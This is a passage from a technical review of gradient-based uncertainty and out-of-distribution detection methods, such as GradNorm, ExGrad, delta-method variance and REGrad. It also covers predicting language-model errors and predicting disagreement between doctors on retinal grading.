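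The strongest earlier method in their comparison was the energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is roughly the negative of the largest logit. It is about −11.05 for the cat photograph and −1.05 for the bird, so it separates two images with the same softmax confidence. The table gives averages over the four OOD collections.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.96 | 79.29 |
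| Energy | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm, all layers | 69.35 | 81.14 |
| GradNorm, last block of hidden layers | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| GradNorm, output layer only | 54.70 | 86.31 |

GradNorm's FPR95 was 16 points lower than the energy score's, but it still accepted more than half of the OOD images. On a second network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm reduced the FPR95 from energy's 51.29% to 41.00% but raised the AUROC only from 87.30 to 88.07, so most of the improvement was near the threshold.

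The result depends heavily on how the gradient is summarized. Huang and colleagues used the L1 norm. With the Euclidean norm, the average FPR95 was 76.83%, about the same as for softmax confidence. They compared norms and layers on the same four OOD collections used for the main result, so the choice may favour GradNorm slightly. The FPR95 also varied with network size, rising from 55.84% to 66.20% in a series of related classifiers when the layers became three times as wide.

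The output layer alone did better than the whole network, which is surprising because Lee and AlRegib's explanation relies on the layers that extract features. The formula for the output-layer gradient suggests a different explanation.

### GradNorm without a gradient

The derivative of D with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/C. It has the same form as the derivative for the predicted label in the handwriting study, with 1/C in place of the 1 or 0 of an ordinary label. The gradient for the whole weight matrix is therefore (p − u)hᵀ, where every entry of u is 1/C. Its L1 norm is the product of two sums:

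GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|

For input A, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the second sum is 0.567 + 0.263 + 0.303, or 1.133. The L1 norm of h is 3, which gives a score of 3.4. For input B, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133, or 0.333, and the score is 1.0. B is therefore more uncertain under GradNorm.

As with the predicted label, this score needs no backward pass, because it equals the length of the feature vector multiplied by a measure of how far the output is from uniform. Huang and colleagues derived this product and tested each factor separately on ImageNet. Each did clearly worse alone than the product did. The feature length had an FPR95 of 71.00% and an AUROC of 74.65%, and the output term had 73.18% and 81.66%.

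They confirmed the formula in another experiment by dividing all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.0625 pushes nearly all the probability onto one class, so the output term is almost the same for every image and only the feature length can vary. The FPR95 was then 70.95%, close to the 71.00% for feature length alone.

The formula also helps to explain why the predicted label works badly here. With the predicted label, the score is 2(1 − c)‖h‖₁, and a high value counts as uncertain. OOD images tend to have a larger 1 − c, which raises the score, but on this network they also tend to have shorter feature vectors, which lowers it. In GradNorm, a flat output and a short feature vector both lower the score. On the SUN scenes, GradNorm's FPR95 was 48 points lower than the predicted-label gradient's. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to GradNorm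 using information from all classes, but much of it could arise because the two factors in the predicted-label score work against each other.

The output term is poorly suited to detecting a classifier's errors when there are many classes. With a thousand classes, it is 1.998 if one class has all the probability and 1.996 if two classes share it equally, while softmax confidence falls from 1 to 0.5. The output term is still 1.8 if a hundred classes share the probability equally. A photograph that could show either of two dog breeds would therefore look almost as certain as a clear one, unless its feature vector were short.

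### Are gradients useful at all?

Igoe and colleagues asked whether gradients contribute anything beyond the two factors in that product. They compared seven gradient scores, including GradNorm, that differ in the labels they use, the norm, and whether they average over labels before or after taking the norm. Their own proposal, ExGrad, draws the label from the network's predicted probabilities and averages the resulting gradient norms. For the output layer this gives

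ExGrad = 2‖h‖₁ × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Like the predicted-label score, it is high for uncertain outputs, as inputs A and B show.

| | Predicted-label gradient | ExGrad | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Input B | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Value that counts as uncertain | High | High | Low |

They tested networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, each with the other two datasets as OOD data, which gives six pairs. The average AUROC was 0.906 for GradNorm and 0.925 for ExGrad. GradNorm's output term alone, without the feature length, averaged 0.935 and did better than the full GradNorm score on five of the six pairs.

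The differences between these averages are small compared with the spread across pairs (standard deviation 0.064 for the output term and 0.092 for GradNorm). Plain softmax confidence reached 0.932, so the output term hardly improves on the baseline either. Still, the gradient method had no advantage over simpler scores on these datasets.

On ImageNet the order was reversed, with GradNorm scoring 0.864 and the output term 0.816, so feature length helped. But the best score in the main comparison, feature length times the negative of the energy score, also requires no gradient. It reached 0.879 and outperformed GradNorm on all four OOD collections. Replacing the L1 norm of h with another measure of its size raised this to 0.917, though Igoe and colleagues chose that measure on the test data and say the comparison is not quite fair.

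ExGrad dropped to 0.694 on ImageNet, perhaps partly because it multiplies an output term that is higher for OOD images by a feature length that is lower for them. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the output term so that both factors are lower for OOD images gave only 0.748, less than the 0.799 for that term alone.

These results refute the claim that GradNorm succeeds because of information found only in gradients. For the output layer, the formula alone is enough to refute it. The results don't show that GradNorm is a bad score, since the product of feature length and output term was useful on ImageNet.

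The case against gradients from deeper layers is weaker, because those gradients also depend on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, which p and h don't determine. Igoe and colleagues computed all seven scores for the output layer and for the whole network. Using the whole network raised the average AUROC of three scores by at most 0.011 and lowered that of the other four by up to 0.025.

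They also tested the idea that large gradients reveal missing features. A network can fit one image to an artificial label by changing its output for that image alone, without learning better features. Their score BatchGrad therefore adds one training image from each class to the loss, so the network must fit the new image without spoiling its fit to the others. If the idea were right, gradients from the whole network should do better than those from the output layer, but their average AUROC was lower, at 0.787 compared with 0.925.

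Nearly all of that gap comes from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the whole-network version scored 0.505 and 0.502 on the two OOD datasets and the output-layer version scored 0.920 and 0.921. On the other four pairs, the versions were within 0.025 of each other, and the whole-network version scored higher on one. These results don't support the missing-features explanation, but they are only weak evidence against it.

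All of these tests also reduce the gradient to a single number. Lee and AlRegib's detector instead keeps a separate norm for each part of the network, since two inputs with the same total norm could differ in how it is distributed over the layers. When Huang and colleagues trained this detector on noise, its FPR95 on textures was 43.39%, compared with 61.42% for GradNorm, but it did much worse than GradNorm on the other three collections. Whether deeper gradients add useful information for unknown OOD sources remains open.

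### Why feature length transfers poorly

GradNorm's results vary widely even on the same datasets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.66 with a small ResNet, and Igoe and colleagues report 99.5 with their network. Lee and colleagues found only 59.43 with a ResNet-18 and 88.75 with a DenseNet. GradNorm is also close to chance on CIFAR-10 in the OpenOOD benchmark.

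ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) tested GradNorm in *GROOD* on two transformers trained on ImageNet, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. The AUROC was between 35 and 48, both for OOD images that resemble ImageNet and for those that don't. Values below 50 mean the score tends to rank OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet images. Neither the uniform target nor the formula guarantees that familiar images have longer feature vectors, and the assumption behind GradNorm's sign fails on these networks.

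In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that methods that rescale a network's activations to detect OOD inputs can fail when the last hidden layer doesn't set negative activations to zero. They did not study GradNorm, but its L1 norm also measures something different in that case, because strongly negative features increase it just as positive ones do.

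### Gradients with respect to features and prototypes

Later methods differentiate with respect to something other than the network's weights. GROOD first computes a prototype for each class, which is the average feature vector of that class's training images. It then adds one artificial OOD prototype made from synthetic features. To create these features, it mixes a training image's early-layer activations in equal parts with the average activations of the second most likely class, then passes the mixture through the remaining layers.

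The distances from h to all the prototypes, with a minus sign, serve as logits for a new softmax. One of its outputs, q, is the probability assigned to the OOD prototype. ElAraby and colleagues then ask how the loss for a known class would change if the OOD prototype, which they call p_ood, moved. The gradient with respect to that prototype is

q × (h − p_ood) / ‖h − p_ood‖₂

This is a vector of length q pointing from the OOD prototype towards h. The final score is the distance from this vector to the nearest vector from a training image. As with GradNorm, a formula replaces the backward pass. If q is close to zero for all training images, their vectors lie near the origin, and the score is roughly the q of the image being scored.

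On CIFAR-10, GROOD reached an AUROC of 91.16 for near-OOD and 93.8 for far-OOD images, compared with 88.03 and 90.73 for softmax confidence. On ImageNet it reached 78.91 and 94.8, compared with 76.02 and 85.23. On CIFAR-100 it was better than softmax confidence on far-OOD images, with 84.44 against 77.76, but slightly worse on near-OOD images, with 78.9 against 80.27. It also worked on the two transformers where GradNorm failed, with an AUROC of 76 on near-OOD and 89 to 91 on far-OOD images.

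ElAraby and colleagues argue that the gradient is necessary because the plain distance to an OOD prototype scored only 79.9 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. But q also depends on the distances to every class prototype, so the full method uses more information than that single distance. The gradient norm without the nearest-neighbour search reached 89.35, which suggests that most of the gain comes from comparing the distances with one another.

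Knowing the OOD source helps GROOD as much as it helped Lee and AlRegib's detector. When ElAraby and colleagues built the OOD prototype from 100 images of the actual test source, the near-OOD result on ImageNet rose from 78.91 to 91.0. They present this as an ideal case, unavailable in practice.

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use a gradient to decide which features to remove. They assume that a high logit depends on a few features that happen to match the class when the image is OOD, but on many features when the image is familiar. The method takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the feature vector, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and computes the energy score from the new logits. It estimates those logits from the gradients to avoid another forward pass.

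If the output layer is linear, as in most classifiers, this gradient is the predicted class's row of the weight matrix W. It is the same for every input assigned to that class, so a stored list of features for each class could replace the backward pass. Linearity also makes the estimate of the new logits exact. Removing the same features can still lower the logit by different amounts for different inputs. Suppose the row is (3, 1, −1) and the method removes the first feature. The logit of an input with h = (2, 1, 0) falls from 7 to 1, while that of an input with h = (0, 7, 0) stays at 7.

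Gu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 7.91% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.55% for energy and 13.92% for the best competing method. These margins warrant caution. In their ImageNet tables, six competing methods have the same results on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-50, down to the second decimal and the standard deviation, which would be very unlikely if the experiments were separate. The FPR95 on CIFAR-100 also differs between two comparisons with the same settings, from 23.15% in the main one to 25.75% in a later one. They did not compare their method with GradNorm.

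Two methods from 2026 continue to take derivatives with respect to features. *TriScore* (2026) includes a boundary probe, Δ²/(‖g‖² + ε), where Δ is a margin, g is its gradient with respect to the features, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This ratio gives a rough estimate of how far the features would have to move to change the prediction. The probe is one of several signals in the final score, and the overall AUROC on unaltered images stayed between 79.7 and 80.5 when the gradient was taken at different layers.

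*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes as the features change. This curvature was larger for OOD inputs and increased as they became less similar to the training data. For softmax cross-entropy with a linear output layer, the second derivatives with respect to h equal Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of class probabilities. The curvature at that layer therefore depends only on the class probabilities and the fixed output weights, and computing it again requires no backward pass.

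## The squared gradient norm as an estimate of parameter uncertainty

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) started from a definition of model uncertainty, whereas most of the gradient scores so far started from an intuition about how much a network would have to relearn. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many others may fit the training data about equally well. The model uncertainty about an answer is the variance of its probability across these settings. A large variance means that the data have not determined the probability. Computing this variance directly would take many networks, but the delta method, an old approximation from statistics, estimates it from the gradient of a single one.

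### The delta method

Let θ* be the trained weights and c(θ) the probability that a network with weights θ would give to the predicted class of one fixed input. At θ* this is the softmax confidence c. Bayesian statistics describes the other possible weights with a posterior distribution, in which weights that fit the data better are more probable. Near θ*, a first-order expansion replaces the network with a linear function of its weights:

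c(θ) ≈ c(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of the probability itself, whereas the earlier scores used the gradient of a loss. The terms c(θ*) and gᵀθ* are constants, so they add nothing to the variance. What remains is gᵀθ, a weighted sum of the network's weights, and the variance of such a sum is

Var[c(θ)] ≈ gᵀ Cov[θ] g

The covariance matrix Cov[θ] describes how much each weight varies over the posterior and which weights vary together. A prediction is therefore uncertain if it depends strongly on weights that the training data don't determine well. Suppose a network has two weights, with variances of 0.01 and 0.09 and no covariance. A prediction with gradient g = (2, 0) has a variance of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and one with g = (0, 1) has a variance of 0.09. The second is more uncertain even though its gradient is shorter.

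The covariance matrix is hard to compute because its size grows with the square of the number of weights (*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, 2019). For a network with a billion weights, it would have 10¹⁸ entries. To estimate it, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, usually invert the Fisher information, a matrix of averaged products of training gradients, and divide the result by the number of training examples. Keeping only the diagonal reduces the matrix to about the size of the network. On GraphCast, a neural weather forecaster, their estimates were about as good as an ensemble's and took only as much computation as one gradient. But computing the Fisher information requires training data, which the developers of large language models rarely release.

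Grünefeld and colleagues eliminate the covariance matrix by assuming that it is isotropic, meaning that every weight has the same variance σ² and no two weights vary together. The formula then becomes σ²‖g‖². Since σ² is the same for every input, it doesn't affect the ranking, and they set it to 1. In the example with two weights, the assumption reverses the order of the scores, which become 4 and 1.

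For the weights of the output layer, the score is easy to compute. The gradient of c equals −c times the gradient of the loss −ln c from the handwriting study, so

‖g‖² = c² × ‖p − e‖² × ‖h‖²

with Euclidean norms throughout. Grünefeld and colleagues pair this score with an estimate of data uncertainty, c(1 − c), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability c. It needs no gradient.

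| | c² | ‖p − e‖² | ‖h‖² | Squared gradient norm | Output variance c(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.81 | 0.0158 | 5 | 0.064 | 0.09 |
| Input B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

With two classes, the last-layer score simplifies to 2c²(1 − c)²‖h‖², which is 2‖h‖² times the square of the output variance c(1 − c). If all feature vectors h had the same length, the estimates of model uncertainty and data uncertainty would rank every input identically. Any difference in ranking must come from the length of h or from earlier layers.

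When there are many classes, the factor c² can also give a confident prediction a higher uncertainty score than an unsure one. If a network spreads its probability evenly over a thousand classes, c² × ‖p − e‖² is about 0.000001. If it gives one class 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the product is about 0.008. If the feature vectors are equally long, the confident prediction's score is about 8,000 times higher.

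### The case for treating all weights alike

Grünefeld and colleagues mainly argue that a covariance matrix built from unsuitable substitute data can be worse than using none. Weights that matter for the substitute data look well determined and the others look poorly determined, so the score understates uncertainty on inputs that resemble the substitute data.

They tested this on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts into 20 classes, then estimated a separate covariance of its output layer for each of four topics (science, computers, recreation, and politics and religion), using 200 posts per topic. For reference, they estimated a covariance from all these posts together. When they ranked 200 test posts, the ranking from the identity matrix had a correlation of 0.979 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.920 to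 0.962 for the single-topic covariances.

The errors of the single-topic covariances also depended on the topic used. After correcting for overall scale, the covariance from computer posts gave computer posts 0.28 times the reference uncertainty and gave posts on politics and religion 1.88 times the reference. With the identity, the ratios for the four topics were between 0.75 and 1.25. Using two or three topics didn't reliably help, since only two of the ten combinations had more even errors than the identity.

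This result supports using the identity matrix as the covariance when the training data are unavailable. A sample drawn from all four topics did better, with a correlation of 0.984, so the training data are still worth using when available. The test may also favour the identity, because Grünefeld and colleagues added an identity matrix to each Fisher matrix before inverting it to estimate the covariance. This pulls every estimated covariance, including the reference, towards the identity.

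Their second argument applies to large networks, where the loss curves steeply along a few directions in weight space and is almost flat along the rest. Inverting the matrix that describes this curvature requires adding a small multiple of the identity, called damping, which determines the result in the flat directions. For a very large network, the damped inverse is therefore close to a multiple of the identity in most directions.

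But the few steep directions may be the ones that matter, because the Fisher information is built from training gradients and its steep directions are those that many training inputs share. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0 in another, with damping of 1. The variances are then 1/101 and 1. If a familiar input's gradient lies along the steep direction and an unfamiliar input's gradient, of the same length, lies along the flat one, the familiar input should get about a hundredth of the uncertainty. Replacing the covariance matrix with the identity gives both inputs the same score, which discards the information about which inputs the training data covered.

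An earlier experiment suggests that this loss is often small in practice. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) replaced the curvature with the identity in a last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. On CIFAR-10, the identity version had an AUROC of 90.01 for near-OOD images and 92.50 for far-OOD images, compared with 89.54 and 92.09 for the best version with curvature. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the two versions differed by at most 0.02. Plain softmax confidence was better than both there, with 83.34 and 90.13, compared with 81.88 and 89.45 for the identity version.

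### Checks against sampled weights

In very small networks, sampling can estimate the variance that the delta method approximates. Grünefeld and colleagues did this by drawing many weight settings from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and measuring how much the predictions varied. They did not use OOD detection as the test, because an input far from the training data need not have high model uncertainty. For instance, a linear classifier can be certain about every input far from its class boundary.

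The table gives the rank correlation with the sampled variance. The Laplace version uses curvature computed from the real training data instead of the identity matrix.

| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace version |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
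| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In three other problems with several classes, the correlation for the gradient norm was between 0.91 and 0.97. On the two-class rings it was only 0.44. Using the real curvature hardly improved this, so most of the error came from something the two versions share, such as the first-order expansion. Some of the agreement could come from the class probabilities alone, because the score and the sampled variance both tend to peak where those probabilities are close to even.

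A regression network outputs an unbounded number, so, unlike in classification, no softmax compresses the effect of changing the weights. In the nonlinear problem, the curvature in the steepest direction was about 15,000 times that in the flattest, and ignoring this difference reduced the correlation from 0.97 to 0.81.

The assumption also works less well for networks of intermediate size. In a separate series of networks on the two-class rings, the rank correlation was 0.97 with 12 weights, fell to between 0.66 and 0.82 with about 1,000 to 20,000 weights, and rose to 0.87 with about a million. Grünefeld and colleagues expect further improvement in language models, which have billions of weights.

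The evidence for this is incomplete. The series was extended to 67 million weights with variational inference, a reference method that needs less computation. The rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the ordinary correlation fell from 0.79 at about 270,000 weights to 0.70 at the largest size. This method also assumes that no two weights vary together, so the reference already includes half of the assumption under test.

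### Predicting wrong answers from language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own probability. Grünefeld and colleagues average these probabilities and take the gradient of the average, which needs one backward pass for the whole answer. The tokens' gradients can reinforce or cancel each other. For example, two tokens with gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an average gradient of zero, because a small change in the first weight makes one token more likely and the other equally less likely.

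The experiments covered four models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The models answered factual questions from TriviaQA, such as the title of Michael Jackson's autobiography, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Another language model graded the answers as right or wrong, and the AUROC measures how well each score separated the two.

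The comparison included two methods that sample additional answers. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. P(True) shows the model its own answer along with sampled alternatives and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "True".

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
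| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance and gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA the gradient norm alone was close to chance. On TruthfulQA the best AUROC, 0.63, came from combining the gradient norm with the output variance. The output variance alone, which requires no gradient, reached 0.60. Adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.027 in a paired test, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.054. This average gain came entirely from two models, Phi-4 (0.59 to 0.69) and OLMo (0.51 to 0.57). For both Llama models the AUROC fell slightly.

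The gradient score is much faster than the sampling methods. For Llama 2 it took 0.12 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 7.1 seconds for P(True) and 11.3 seconds for semantic entropy. These times exclude generating the original answer. But Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that results vary too much between models for the score to be reliable on individual answers.

### Why confident errors escape

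Like the predicted-label gradient, this score is close to zero when a model is confident in a wrong answer. A better approximation would not help, because the exact variance is also small. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the fact that a probability with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). This limit is 0.25 for a mean of 0.5 but only 0.0099 for a mean of 0.99, however much the logits vary between weight settings. To correct for this, they divide the variance by 2μ, which makes rare classes more visible, but the corrected value still approaches zero as the mean approaches 1.

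Confident errors are common in language models. A model may have learned a false statement from its training data, and other weights that fit the same data would probably reproduce it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's sampled answers all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) measured certainty using token probabilities and semantic entropy, and found that models can also be certain of a wrong answer when they know the right one.

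Grünefeld and colleagues use this to explain the difference between their two benchmarks. They argue that on TriviaQA a model can be as confident in remembered mistakes as in remembered facts, while TruthfulQA creates a conflict between the popular answer and the true one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) instead interprets TruthfulQA as a test of misconceptions that models repeat with confidence. In its experiment, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. If this interpretation is right, confident errors occur on both benchmarks and can't explain why the scores did better on one of them.

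### Failure to transfer between models

The AUROC values in the table come from a logistic regression fitted to labelled answers from the same model. Grünefeld and colleagues also fitted it on three models and tested it on the fourth. In this test, the gradient norm alone had an average AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than chance.

They attribute this partly to the unknown σ², which differs between models and makes their gradient norms incomparable. But a logistic regression with a single input can only keep the ranking or reverse it, and a change of scale in the test model does not affect which of the two happens. The individual results look like reversals. On TruthfulQA, Phi-4's AUROC was 0.63 with a regression fitted to its own answers and 0.37, exactly 1 − 0.63, with one fitted to the other three models. Differences in scale could still cause a reversal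 during fitting. For example, if the most accurate of the three training models also has the largest gradients, the regression may associate large gradients with right answers.

Dividing the score by the squared norm of the model's weights did not help, and the average was then 0.46 on both benchmarks. Using the gradient norm on a new language model therefore requires labelled answers from that model, at least to check whether large values indicate errors.

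### Using the direction of the gradient

When labelled answers are available, a method can use the gradient's direction as well as its length. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses only the direction. It appends a fixed response, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to each question and computes the gradient of the loss on that response for one weight matrix in each layer. It then measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the average gradients for questions the model answered correctly, questions it answered incorrectly and questions it declined to answer. A small trained network turns these similarities into a prediction.

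On TriviaQA the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 for eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.52 to 0.57 for the models' own judgement. Grünefeld and colleagues found the opposite order for these two baselines, with 0.55 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for the model's own judgement, measured as P(True). The studies used different models and asked for the judgement in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly.

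*Grad Detect* learns from examples to predict which questions a model tends to get wrong. It does not measure uncertainty about a particular answer, because its gradient depends on the question and the fixed response, not on the answer the model gives. If the model answered a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, the score would be the same both times.

### An upper bound on the effect of random weight changes

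Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, had earlier offered a different justification for gradient scores. They start from perturbation methods, which add small random noise to the weights and measure how far the output probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small noise, they prove that the average divergence is at most

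Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ ln pₖ‖ × (average size of the noise)

The sum is the expected gradient norm, which Igoe and colleagues call ExGrad. Inputs with a small expected gradient norm must therefore have stable predictions, but inputs with a large one may also have stable predictions.

The bound is also very loose. The proof keeps only the first-order term of the divergence, −Σₖ pₖ ∇ ln pₖ · Δθ, where Δθ is the noise. Since pₖ ∇ ln pₖ equals ∇pₖ and the probabilities always sum to one, this term is zero. The divergence really begins with the second-order term. For independent noise with variance σ² on every weight, its average is

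(σ²/2) × Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ ln pₖ‖²

For input A, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the nine output weights, this is about 0.00005, while the bound is about 0.016. The inequality holds, but the bound is more than 300 times too large, and it becomes looser as the noise shrinks.

To connect random noise with the real posterior, Wang and Ji assume unlimited training data, so that the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around θ*. They argue that equal noise on every weight then approximates this posterior. Both distributions shrink to a point, but their shapes can still differ. If two weights have variances of 1/N and 100/N after N examples, both variances approach zero, but one is always 100 times the other. For finite data, Wang and Ji's error bound becomes small only if the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so it would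 need well over 100 trillion images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

Another of their proofs shows that gradients vanish on familiar inputs, but it assumes that all training examples near the input have the same label. It therefore doesn't cover a familiar but ambiguous photograph, whose gradient can be large because of data uncertainty.

Their own score, REGrad, adds up the squared gradient norms for all classes, weighting each by the square root of that class's probability. This gives unlikely classes more influence than they have in ExGrad. The full method also gives deeper layers more weight and averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. The table shows AUROC for OOD detection, multiplied by 100.

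| Familiar data | OOD data | Entropy | ExGrad | Full REGrad method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.86 | 88.87 | 92.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.84 | 88.23 | 91.11 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 89.64 | 88.57 | 91.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 53.38 | 79.99 | 88.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 42.28 | 76.93 | 79.11 |

The gain over entropy is between 1 and 4 points on the first three pairs. The gains on CIFAR-100 are much larger, mainly because entropy did unusually badly there, at about chance on one OOD set and below chance on the other. Wang and Ji report an AUROC of 10.67 for GradNorm on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. A value this low suggests that they used the wrong sign. With the original sign, the AUROC would be 89.33, higher than REGrad's 88.06.

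The new class weights contributed little to REGrad's results. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they raised the AUROC from ExGrad's 88.87 to 89.64. The layer weights raised it to 90.33, and the noisy copies to 92.32. In another comparison, using layers besides the last improved the results, which bears on Igoe and colleagues' doubt about gradients from deeper in the network. With SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, REGrad scored 90.22 with all layers weighted equally and 88.21 with the last layer alone.

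REGrad was barely better than entropy at ranking a network's own errors, averaging 0.904 versus 0.902 over four datasets on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking. Wang and Ji also used the scores to choose which images to label next, which tests model uncertainty more directly because additional data should reduce it. Average accuracy was 48.8% with REGrad, 47.1% with ExGrad and 46.0% with entropy. Most of REGrad's advantage over ExGrad came from MNIST, where accuracy was 75.3% versus 69.9%, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.2 points over repeated runs. On the other three datasets, REGrad's lead was less than one point.

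## A second network that predicts disagreement between doctors

An auxiliary network is a second model trained to output an uncertainty score. Unlike a gradient score, which can only use what the first network has already learned, it can also learn from information that the first network's labels leave out, such as how much the people who labelled an image disagreed. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction with Applications to Healthcare*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict disagreement between doctors about photographs of the eye. They wanted to find patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion, and published the final version in 2019 as *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*.

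### Turning grades into a target

The photographs show the back of the eye, and doctors grade them for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Grade 1 means no disease, and grades 2 to 5 mean mild, moderate, severe and proliferative disease. A patient with a grade of 3 or higher needs a specialist.

If pₖ is the share of doctors who chose grade k, the disagreement about an image is

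U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

U is the probability that two grades drawn at random from the distribution differ. Suppose five doctors give one photograph the grades 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so U is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.32. Raghu and colleagues turned values above 0.3 into a target of 1 and lower values into 0, so this photograph has a target of 1. With five grades or fewer, a single dissenting doctor always puts U above the threshold. With six grades, one dissenter gives a U of only 0.28.

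They made a second target from the variance of the grades, which also depends on how far apart the grades are. The variance in the example is 0.16, below their threshold of about 2/9, so the variance target is 0. If the fifth doctor had chosen grade 5 instead of 3, U would still be 0.32, but the variance would be 1.44 and both targets would be 1.

Raghu and colleagues compared two ways to estimate disagreement for a new image. "Uncertainty via classification" trains a classifier to reproduce the distribution of grades, then applies the formula for U (or the variance) to its output probabilities. "Direct uncertainty prediction" trains a network directly on the 0/1 target.

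About 65% of the training images had only one grade, so they could not show disagreement, and the rest were too few to train a large image network well. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 300 units, on the feature vectors h of an existing retinopathy classifier. Its AUROC for disagreement was 78.1 (multiplied by 100, like all retinal results in this section). When they trained it on the classifier's logits instead, the AUROC fell to 75.9, so the feature vectors contained information about disagreement that the logits had lost.

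### Why reading disagreement from a classifier is biased

The formal argument assumes that doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose doctors can distinguish two patients' images but the model cannot. For the first patient, 90% of doctors choose grade 1 and 10% choose grade 2. For the second, the shares are reversed. The disagreement is 0.18 in both cases. A classifier can do no better than average the two distributions, so it gives each grade a probability of 0.5, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. A network trained to predict disagreement averages 0.18 and 0.18, so it outputs the correct value.

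The classifier's estimate is too high because it averages the grades before computing the disagreement. U is concave, so its value for an averaged distribution is at least as large as the average of its values for the separate distributions. On average, the classifier-based estimate is therefore either correct or too high. The excess is the sum, over all grades, of the variance of pₖ among patients the model can't distinguish. In the example, each of the two probabilities has a variance of 0.16, and their sum, 0.32, is the difference between 0.5 and 0.18. The paper's appendix puts the sum inside the variance, which must be a mistake, because the probabilities always add up to one and the result would be zero.

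The proof assumes that the doctors saw everything in the model's input. It also assumes that both models have learned the exact average for every input, and it uses the disagreement of the whole population of doctors, not just the two or three who graded an image. Even then, the direct prediction is correct only on average. If two patients look identical but one has a disagreement of 0 and the other 0.5, the prediction is 0.25 for both.

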